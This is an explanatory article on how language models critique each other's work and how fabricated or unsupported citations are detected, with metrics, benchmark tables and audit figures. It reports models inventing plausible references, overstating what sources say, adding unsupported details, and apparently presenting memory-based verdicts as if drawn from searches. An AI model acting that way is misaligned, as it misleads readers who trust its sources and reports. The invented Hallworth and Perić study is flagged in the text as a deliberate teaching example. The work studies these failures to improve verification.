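# What language models cannot reliably check in each other's work, and what people must check

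## What happens when one model checks another

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of existing writing. Its prose is just as fluent when the facts are wrong, so somebody has to check them. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, but fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. One shortcut is to give the text to a second model, or back to the first one, and ask what is wrong with it.

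*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. In Microsoft's Researcher, an assistant that compiles reports for office workers, an OpenAI GPT model writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery. This is the default wherever a customer has enabled Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*.

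### The loop

In the simplest procedure, an author model writes a draft, and a second model, the critic, is instructed to find faults in it. The critic returns a list, which might include two figures that contradict each other, a sentence that needs a source, or an argument that skips a step. The author model revises the draft using the list, and the new version goes either back to the critic or to a person.

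*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual practice as one or two rounds of criticism, ending when the draft seems good enough. It distinguishes this from a loop that runs until a program, such as a set of software tests, reports a pass. The difference is important because in the usual practice a model judges whether the draft is good enough.

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI, which runs one of the large conferences on artificial intelligence, gave every paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system produced 22,977 of these reviews in less than a day. A model first went through the paper in five passes, each looking for a different sort of weakness. It could use a Python interpreter in two of the passes and web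 search in one. The model then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. A further critic checked the quality of the final version, and a person inspected that critic's judgements for problems, such as a review that revealed an author's identity.

Revision can remove correct criticisms as well as fix mistakes. To test the system, the team planted errors in published papers. The pass that deals with a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted errors about significance, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

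### Who does the criticising

In self-critique, one model both writes and reviews the work, usually with a separate prompt for each task. This takes little compute, but the model may well miss the same errors in review that it missed while writing. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness circularity.

Microsoft's Critique uses another company's model as the critic. This costs about 20% more than using one model, according to Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026).

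A panel uses several critics that read the text separately, then combines their verdicts by some rule, often a vote. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes one that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024, the Panel of LLM evaluators, which pools the scores of several lighter models from different model families. It matched human judgements more closely than a single large model did, at a seventh of the cost. But pooling hides a lone critic's dissent, and that critic may be the one that found the fault.

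In a debate, each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds, so mistakes can spread between them as well as corrections. The participants may also be less varied than they seem. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested both a panel of different models and a debate system whose agents all came from a single model.

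### A paragraph with three faults

Suppose the organisers of a conference ask a model for a short case for AI reviewing, and it writes this:

*Reviewer Fatigue at Scale* (Hallworth and Perić, 2021) showed that human reviewers miss a third of the errors in the papers they read. At AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues showed that AI reviews are more accurate than human ones. We therefore propose a new method in which several smaller models from different families score each paper and the organisers pool their votes.

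It reads well enough, but there is no study by Hallworth and Perić. The names, the title and the figure were all made up for this example.

The second source is real, but the sentence overstates its findings. The team ran a voluntary survey of authors and committee members. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, but also somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. The survey measured these mixed opinions, not which kind of review was more accurate.

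As for the new method, it is the panel that Verga and colleagues had already published in 2024.

### What would settle each point

*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicted that documents will soon come with a checklist showing that Claude, Gemini and GPT have each confirmed that the factual claims are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is novel and the writing is readable. These boxes look alike on the page, but the models have very different grounds for ticking each one.

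Consistency is easy for a model to check, at least in principle, because everything it needs is in the text. If a paragraph gave the number of papers as 22,977 in one sentence and 29,000 in the next, a model could find the contradiction without consulting another source, though it might still miss it.

An existence check establishes whether a cited work exists and whether its title, authors, venue and date are right, including, for example, whether Hallworth and Perić wrote their study. A reader can usually settle this with a library catalogue or a publisher's index, and two people who look up the same entry will rarely disagree.

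The record for the AAAI-26 claim is fine, but somebody still has to do a support check, which means opening the source and deciding whether it says what the sentence attributes to it. "Proved" is clearly too strong here. If the paragraph had said that the pilot "suggests" AI reviews are better at finding errors, careful readers might well disagree about whether the source supported it.

Checking novelty means deciding whether an idea differs in substance from what is already known, which is harder still. The checker has to compare the idea with the whole literature and needs a standard for when two ideas count as the same, such as whether a panel with a slightly different voting rule is new. One earlier paper with the same idea is enough to disprove a claim of novelty, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the claim, because it may have used the wrong words. Yin (2026), in *Grading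 the Graders*, makes a similar point about mathematical checks: substituting a proposed solution into an equation can confirm that it works, but cannot show that there are no other solutions.

Finally, running a program can settle some questions, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a proof in a formal language compiles. A model's opinion of the proof doesn't affect whether it compiles. The example paragraph contains nothing that can be checked this way, and neither does most ordinary prose.

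### What a critic can tell from the text alone

If two researchers called Hallworth and Perić had published *Reviewer Fatigue at Scale* in 2021, with exactly that finding, the model's paragraph would be identical. A critic that sees only the paragraph, and whose training left it with no information about the study either way, would therefore get the same input whether or not the study existed. Even a cleverer critic would have no basis for giving different verdicts in the two cases, so whether it accepted or rejected the reference, it would be wrong in one of them.

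The same argument applies to the other two faults. The sentence about AAAI-26 would read the same if the pilot had measured accuracy, and the proposal would read the same if Verga and colleagues had never written their paper.

The critic can judge whether a reference is plausible, for example whether the title sounds like a title and whether a study might report such a finding. This is somewhat useful, since an odd-looking reference deserves a second look. But the author model works by producing likely words, so the references it fabricates tend to look plausible.

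*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the two-worlds case. Models judged claims about invented people, about whom they could remember nothing, and accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. Their answers depended on the text in the prompt. With no supporting report, they accepted almost nothing. With one report from an invented news outlet, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims; with three word-for-word copies of the report, it accepted 71%. For phi4, another small model, the figures were 21% and 90%. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed the evidence better by distinguishing copies from differently worded reports, but it still relied on the text in the prompt.

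In practice, a critic model has usually been trained on many papers and can recognise a famous one, or a garbled version of its title. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to classify 792 physics references as correct, altered in a detail such as the year or an author, or wholly fabricated. From memory, GPT 5.4 classified 65% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%, compared with about a third expected from guessing. With web search, they improved to 74%, 82% and 79% respectively.

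A critic model can sometimes report when it is unsure, but its confidence comes from the same source as its answer. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that self-checks, model judges and debates all measure models' internal states rather than whether their answers are true. It cites research from 2024 in which ranges that models gave as 99% certain contained the right answer only 65% of the time. Tayal and colleagues conclude that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback cannot identify what is missing.

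The solution is to base the verdict on outside evidence, meaning evidence that is in neither the text nor the model's memory, such as a database entry, the source itself, or the result of running a program. It is doubtful whether a second model's verdict counts. Yin classes it as external but not independent, arguing that the two models' errors arise in the same way.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

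There are several ways to measure how good a critic is, and the studies in this field do not all report the same one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a critic checks 100 references, of which 20 are fabricated.

| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Critic passes it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real faults that the critic flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. Some studies combine precision and catch rate into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.73 here.

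A catch rate means little by itself, since a critic that flagged everything would score 100%. The AAAI system caught 64% of 783 planted errors, against 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. That is a real improvement, but the figures don't show how many sound passages the same reviews flagged. Survey respondents did find the AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues.

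Precision also depends on how common the faults are. If the same critic, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 references of which only 20 are fabricated, it still catches 16 but now raises 98 false alarms, so its precision falls to 14%.

There is often no record of whether a reference supports a claim or whether an idea is new, so researchers use a person's verdict as the standard, called a human reference label, and measure how often the critic agrees with it. Raw agreement makes the critic look better than it is. If the columns in the table were a person's verdicts, the critic would agree with the person on 88 of 100 items, but a critic that passed every reference without reading it would agree on 80.

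Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each party handed out its verdicts at random, at its own usual rate. In the table the person calls 20% of the references fabricated and the critic flags 24%. By chance they would both flag 0.20 × 0.24 of the items and both pass 0.80 × 0.76 of them, which makes pₑ 0.656. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is what the critic that passes everything would get. For comparison, Vanbelle and colleagues work through a case in which two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, for a kappa of 0.69.

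On the pile of 1,000, raw agreement rises to 90% because nearly everything in it is sound and the critic passes most of it, but kappa drops to 0.21.

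## Checking that a cited source exists

The invented reference to Hallworth and Perić looks real because references follow a regular pattern of surnames, year, title and journal. When a language model cites a famous paper, the most likely next words are usually correct because its training text repeated them many times. If that text barely mentioned a paper, or if nobody has published one on the point, the model still produces likely words, such as a surname common in the field, a recent year and a title made from the topic's usual vocabulary.

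Real cases fit this account. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references auditors checked were made up. Each fake concerned the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that the names in invented references match a real researcher less often than those in genuine ones. When they do match, the researcher has on average 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable genuine references, since a model is more likely to produce a prolific author's name.

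### Guessing instead of leaving a blank

A model could simply leave out a reference that it can't recall. Some models are much better at holding back than others, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) shows. This test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and gives each model a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

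This rate is how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't get the question right. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The two companies' figures are only roughly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October.

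A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less often when it lacks the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, so it is presumably the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right.

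These questions aren't about references, so the rates don't measure how many references a model will invent. But a critic working from memory is in a similar position, since it often has to give a verdict on a work it knows nothing about.

In the physics test by Khajavi and colleagues, three models working from memory were worse at detecting altered details in real works, such as a wrong year or author, than at detecting wholly invented works. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and catch rate, were 46–58% for altered works and 64–82% for invented ones. Web search raised the scores to 62–74% for altered works and 84–92% for invented ones. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the fakes, and a newer model might well write more convincing ones.

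### Looking a reference up

A checker with access to records has to find the references in a document, split each one into fields such as title and authors, search for a matching record, and decide whether the cited work exists. Each step can fail, and most failures make a real work look invented.

**Reading the document.** A PDF records where characters sit on the page, but generally not which of them form a title. References also run across columns and page breaks, and their style varies by journal. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) compared ways of extracting fields such as author and title. A rule-based parser got the authors right in 85.6% of cases, and adding a language model that reread the text raised this to 98.2%. The best version for titles, which also used an image of the entry, got 98.5% right. At that rate, a list of 60 references will still contain about one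 garbled title, which may not match anything in a database.

The researchers' own checker, CiteTracer, wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 valid references as fabricated when it received them as BibTeX, a format that labels each field. When it read references from PDFs, it wrongly flagged 69 of 1,015. Hallucinator, an open-source tool, has results for only 579 of those 1,015, presumably because its parser failed to extract the rest.

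No database holds everything, so checkers usually search several. The system that Khajavi and colleagues built starts with arXiv, a large server for preprints (papers posted before or without journal publication), if the reference seems to come from there. It then searches the general scholarly indexes Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally the web. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that runs entirely offline, so that a reviewer needn't send a confidential manuscript to an outside service. It searches local copies of three databases that mostly cover computer science and neighbouring fields, so a history book or a medical trial could easily be missing from all three.

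The audit by Zhao and colleagues illustrates how much coverage matters. Their first search, in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of references. A checker that stopped there would have reported about one reference in twenty as non-existent. Removing items that were not academic works, such as news articles, cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and repairing badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%. The team then searched for the remainder in Google Scholar.

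**Comparing the titles.** Authors' names appear as initials or vanish behind "et al.", and journals have several abbreviations, so many checkers rely mainly on the title. A common measure of similarity is

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer title)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. HalluCiteChecker accepts a match at 0.9 or above.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations: What Current Tools Can and Cannot Do* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers, and its title shows how measuring title similarity by counting edits can go wrong. The title has 84 characters without the colon. Changing "Citations" to "Quotations" takes three edits and gives a similarity of 0.96, so a reference to a paper that doesn't exist passes. People often leave off the subtitle, which takes 37 edits and gives 0.56, so a correct reference fails.

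A paper may appear on arXiv in 2023 and in a conference's proceedings in 2025, sometimes under a slightly different title. A reference to either version is correct, but a checker that accepts only one venue and one year will reject one of them. If the checker is too tolerant, it will miss cases when a model gives the wrong year.

Many citation-checking tools can answer only "real" or "fake". Li and colleagues added a middle verdict for cases that a person should settle, such as when a reference has "Kate" and the record has "Katherine", or when no public source lists the page numbers. When a detail was missing from public sources, GPT-5.5 chose the middle verdict only 4% of the time and called most of the references fabricated. This was correct, because the researchers had made up those details. But no record contradicted them, and the model would have had the same evidence if the details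 had been real but unrecorded.

### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part test of reference checkers. The generated set contains 3,586 verified references from bibliographic databases and 2,500 faulty ones made by altering real entries. Of the faulty references, 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors, and 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier. The real-world set contains 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. At least two team members reviewed each reference, and the team dropped any on which they could not agree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the cases that are hardest for a checker.

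They count a reference as sound only if its title, authors, identifier, venue and year all agree with the record. Any other reference counts as fake, even if the cited work exists.

The matching rules make this somewhat less strict. They accept initials, shortened author lists, and a gap of up to two years between a preprint and its published version. Academic titles must match word for word, apart from punctuation and capitals. This rule catches "Quotations" in the example above, but taken literally it also rejects the reference without its subtitle. The team's printed instructions for the judging model are looser than the formula, since they accept a reference if its title and authors match and its venue and year are reasonably close.

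The team's system reads the references, looks for them in a store of works it has already verified, then searches the web and finally scholarly databases. The model Gemini 3 Flash compares each reference with the search results and is instructed to use only those results. The table compares the system's results with those of three general models and GPTZero, a commercial checking service.

| Checker | Catch rate, generated set | False-alarm rate, generated set | Catch rate, real-world set | False-alarm rate, real-world set |
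|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the generated set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Anyone who had tested it only on the generated set would have thought its flags completely trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly every reference in the generated set, but only about a quarter of the sound references in the real-world set.

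Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is a good stand-in for real manuscripts, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both. That comparison leaves out the sound references, which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the time in the generated set and 47% of the time in the manuscripts. The rate plausibly rose because the sound references in the generated set came from tidy database entries, while those in manuscripts are messier, but this can't explain why Claude did better on the manuscripts.

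Unreliable searching may partly explain the commercial models' weak results. Surprised by these results, the team tried the models in their web interfaces, where some of the reasoning is visible. Even when explicitly told to look for outside evidence, the models did not reliably run a verifiable search, and it was often unclear where their evidence came from. A verdict that seems to come from a database may therefore come from the model's memory. A user can guard against this by asking for a link to the record and opening it.

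### Five tools and some newer models

Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 faulty and 71 sound.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
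| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it flagged about half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so on these documents its flag was no evidence of a fault. Its makers designed it for papers in the format of one computational linguistics association, which may partly explain the result. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' failures to faulty extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting, gaps in the databases, limits on automated queries and complicated set-up.

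The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faults came from one document. Still, the false-alarm rates, from 28% to 75%, are far above the 5% that Shi and colleagues report for their system. The difference might come from the tools, the documents or the care researchers take in setting up their own system, and only a test of all six on the same references could show which.

Li and colleagues tested more recent models on 2,450 references they built from real entries, mostly in computer science. With BibTeX input, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the fabricated or altered references and wrongly labelled 6% of the sound ones as fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 46%, also with few false alarms. CiteTracer caught nearly all of the fabricated or altered references and wrongly rejected 3% of the sound ones.

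These figures look much better than those for GPT-5.2 on real manuscripts, but they come from tidy entries, on which GPT-5.2 also did well. Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated. It classed 97% as fabricated and left the rest for a person to decide. This set contains no sound references, so it can't show how often the system would wrongly flag them in real submissions. None of these studies covers the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Their lower guessing rates might make them better checkers, but this hasn't been tested.

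### How common fabricated references are

Two large audits from 2026 estimate how many fabricated references reach the literature. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Even before ChatGPT, some titles matched no record because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The team used that earlier unmatched rate as a baseline and counted only the excess above it, without trying to identify individual fake references.

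By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few non-existent references among many real ones. The excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models.

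The other audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*. They first checked identifiers, the numbers that link a reference to its record. If the record belonged to a different work, their system searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) notes that the team used AI to separate real fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

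A check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' estimate of the share of references that are fabricated is about eighteen times higher for August 2025 than the Lancet audit's is for early 2026. CIDRAP gives the Lancet figure as 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.015% of references at about 39 verified references per paper.

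Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The Lancet team checked only references that had an identifier, and an invented reference may well have none. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated their system's precision at 91%, but not how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues include references without identifiers, but their excess could contain some real works if authors have started citing more material that the databases don't cover. It seems reasonable to treat the Lancet figure as a minimum and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rougher estimate of the total.

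Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote a particular reference. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent sources.

### Links from models and research agents

The audits measure the hallucinated references that remain after authors have had a chance to check them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines web links, rather than bibliographic entries, in output taken directly from the models. It counts a link as hallucinated if the link doesn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy from any date. A dead link with an archived copy probably once led to a real page.

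Ten commercial systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, hallucinated between 3% and 13% of their links. Eight were models with web search, and two were research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. The agents did worse on average, at 10.7% against 4.8%, but they differed widely. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3% and supplied most of the agents' links. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents blend addresses from pages they have visited, while others may cite only pages they have opened.

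Many of these errors are easy to remove. The team gave three models a small program that tests each link and looks it up in the archive, then let the models correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, usually because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. A sample opened in a real browser suggested that nearly nine in ten of these were fine. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had just flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

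### What a flag is worth

Suppose a preprint server runs CiteAudit's system on 10,000 references, and 0.39% of them are non-existent, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv in August 2025. That makes 39 fabricated references and 9,961 others. On real manuscripts, the system's catch rate was 444 out of 467, or 95.1%, and its false-alarm rate was 149 out of 2,889, or 5.2%. Then:

- it flags about 37 of the 39 fabricated references;
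- it also flags about 514 of the 9,961 others;
- in total it flags about 551, of which 37, or nearly 7%, are fabricated.

So about fourteen out of fifteen flagged references would be to works that exist. The checker is still useful, because a person now has 551 references to look at instead of 10,000, and only about 2 fabricated ones remain among the 9,449 that passed. But an editor who rejected papers because of a flag alone would mostly be punishing authors for citing obscure or awkwardly formatted sources.

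The result depends heavily on the setting. The same system's precision would be about 26% at SSRN's estimated rate of 1.91%. With GPT-5.2's real-world error rates, the arXiv batch would produce nearly 4,800 flags, and fewer than 1% of them would be correct.

The calculation also mixes two definitions of a faulty reference. Zhao and colleagues count a reference as faulty only if its title doesn't exist, while Shi and colleagues also count a real title with the wrong authors. Under the first definition, 1,500 of their 2,500 generated faults would not be fabrications.

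For the example, this means the catch rate for wholly invented works may be higher than 95.1%, because they were easier to detect in other tests. It also means the 9,961 references to existing works would include some with real mistakes, which the system should flag. The Lancet paper cites reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. If even a fraction of those errors were serious enough to break CiteAudit's rules, there would be many more than 551 flags. A larger share of the flags would be justified, but less than 7% would point to an invented work.

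### What is left for a person

Once a checker has the right record, the remaining work is mostly comparing details such as titles and surnames, which takes little judgement and which a program can do the same way every time. Khajavi and colleagues built a system that runs the search separately and uses a model only to compare the reference with the record found. Its F1 score was 98% for invented works but 82% for altered details, because somebody has to decide which differences matter.

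The hardest cases for a person come when the search finds nothing. The work may be invented, or it may be a thesis, a local report or a book in a language that the databases cover badly. An editor can try a library catalogue or the publisher's own list, or ask the author for a copy. An author who has used the source should usually be able to supply one.

A search can also return a match for a source that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. If several papers copy the same invented reference, a search will find several mentions of it but no publication. Their audit accepted a title as real when Google Scholar showed consistent citations of it in several papers, so it may have missed some invented references. CiteAudit's judge is instructed to reject such citations as evidence and look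 for an independent record, such as a publisher's page.

A person also has to decide what a wrong detail means. A wrong year may be a typo, but a real title listed with four authors who never worked together suggests that nobody opened the paper. Li and colleagues ask for a manual check before any editorial decision and warn against treating a bibliographic error as proof of misconduct. Opening the source is the surest way to check that it exists, and a reader has to open it anyway to see whether it supports the claim.

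## Checking that a source supports the claim

The sentence about AAAI-26 in the example paragraph cites a real paper but overstates its findings. A language model can look for faults like this by comparing a sentence with its source, and researchers call a model used this way a judge. A judge has an advantage over a critic working from memory because the source is in its prompt. It can still misread the source, or differ from a human reader on what counts as support.

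### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a report cites the AAAI-26 paper for this sentence: "The AAAI system wrote 22,977 reviews in less than a day and found more technical errors than human reviewers did." The paper supports the first claim but not the second, since its survey measured only what respondents thought of the reviews. A judge that must label the whole sentence "supported" or "unsupported" will be wrong about half of it. A thorough checker therefore splits sentences into single claims first, though several of the studies below use whole sentences, which are easier to separate.

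Splitting an answer into claims can drop some of them without anyone noticing. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes legal answers and audits each claim against the clause it cites. Two law-trained annotators tested the audit, but they labelled claims the system had already extracted, so the test couldn't reveal any it had dropped.

The next step is to pair each claim with its source, which is hard because writers often put one citation after several sentences. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) assigns a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, credits a citation only to the nearest claim before it. The choice of rule makes little difference for most models, but GPT-4.1 mini tends to group its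 citations at the end of an answer. The share of its claims that have a citation rises from 50% under the nearest-claim rule to 86% if each citation can cover up to five claims.

The judge needs the source's text but may not be able to get it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download 396,670 web pages that models had cited and succeeded with 58%. Long documents are also a problem. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, cut each passage into overlapping windows and count a claim as supported if any window supports it. They warn that reading only the beginning makes the share of claims judged unsupported several times higher.

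An ordinary word search can help find the right passage. In a test by Goo and colleagues on questions about research papers, word search ranked the correct passage first in 69% of cases, compared with 3% for a random choice. But a passage that contradicts a claim uses much the same words as one that supports it, so a person or model still has to read the passage to tell which it does.

Some claims have no single passage that supports them. In a sample audit from GANDR, the system wrote that a contract does not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The judge fairly marked the claim as unsupported, since that clause has nothing to do with ownership, but no other single clause could have supported it either. To confirm that something is missing from a contract, a checker has to read the whole contract.

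### How a real source fails to support a claim

Imagine a survey of 400 nurses at two hospitals. The paper reports that nurses on night shifts had more headaches than nurses on day shifts, except among those under 30. A model might cite it for any of these sentences:

| Citing sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| Nurses on night shifts have more headaches than nurses on day shifts. | It leaves out the exception for nurses under 30. |
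| People aged 30 or over who work nights have more headaches. | The survey covered only nurses. |
| Night shifts give nurses aged 30 or over more headaches. | The survey found a correlation, which might have another cause. |
| Nurses aged 30 or over take more sick leave if they work nights. | The topic is right, but the survey has no finding on sick leave. |
| Ibuprofen relieves headaches. | This is true, but the survey did not test it. |

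If the claim in the last sentence matches what a model judge learned about medicine in training, the judge may accept the citation without detecting that it points to the wrong paper.

In real failures, the quotation often supports only part of the claim. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 advised that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The quotation it attached recommends the aspirin but doesn't mention 12 weeks. Another model, GLM-5.2, named two statins as the preferred drugs for certain patients and gave their doses, but its quotation named the drugs without the doses.

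Added details like these were the most common fault. Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that its quotations did not fully support, and 347 of them added an unsupported detail. Another 40 stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did, 9 applied a recommendation to a wider group, and only 5 turned an association into a cause. The sources were clinical guidelines, which consist largely of recommendations, so the last figure might be higher for papers that report correlations.

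Researchers also plant errors to test judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a report describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating mathematical functions, as a finite sum, but cites a textbook page that defines it as an infinite sum. The page is on the right topic, so a judge that checks only for relevance would accept the citation.

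### How often cited claims fail

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models web search and had them answer research questions with citations. A program tested whether each link worked. A model then judged whether the linked page was relevant and, separately, whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. A sentence failed the support test if the page contradicted it, didn't contain the facts, or left the matter uncertain.

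For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a relevant page, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual test. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

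The team also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall from 2 to 150 calls is 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's is much larger. Some of these figures may be based on few citations. For example, the published percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 at ten calls are what 39 citations would give. The overall decline is therefore more reliable than the change from one call count to the next.

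Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models become overloaded and mix up facts from different pages. That is plausible, but a model that has read more may also write denser sentences that combine several sources, which a judge will fail if it compares them with one source at a time.

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tests Chinese legal research reports, also found that more searching can make citations less trustworthy. It marks each citation on whether the authority exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the point at issue, then multiplies the three marks to give a trust score between 0 and 1. When a model that could already search statutes could also search court cases, its average trust score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Its 72 reports contained 146 case citations, up from 4 when it had no search tools. The extra cases made the reports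 better documented but gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. The judge saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% (Kimi K3) and 79.0% (GPT-5 mini) of the claims that had a genuine quotation. Claude Opus 5 copied its quotations perfectly, but they fully supported only 38% of the claims they were attached to.

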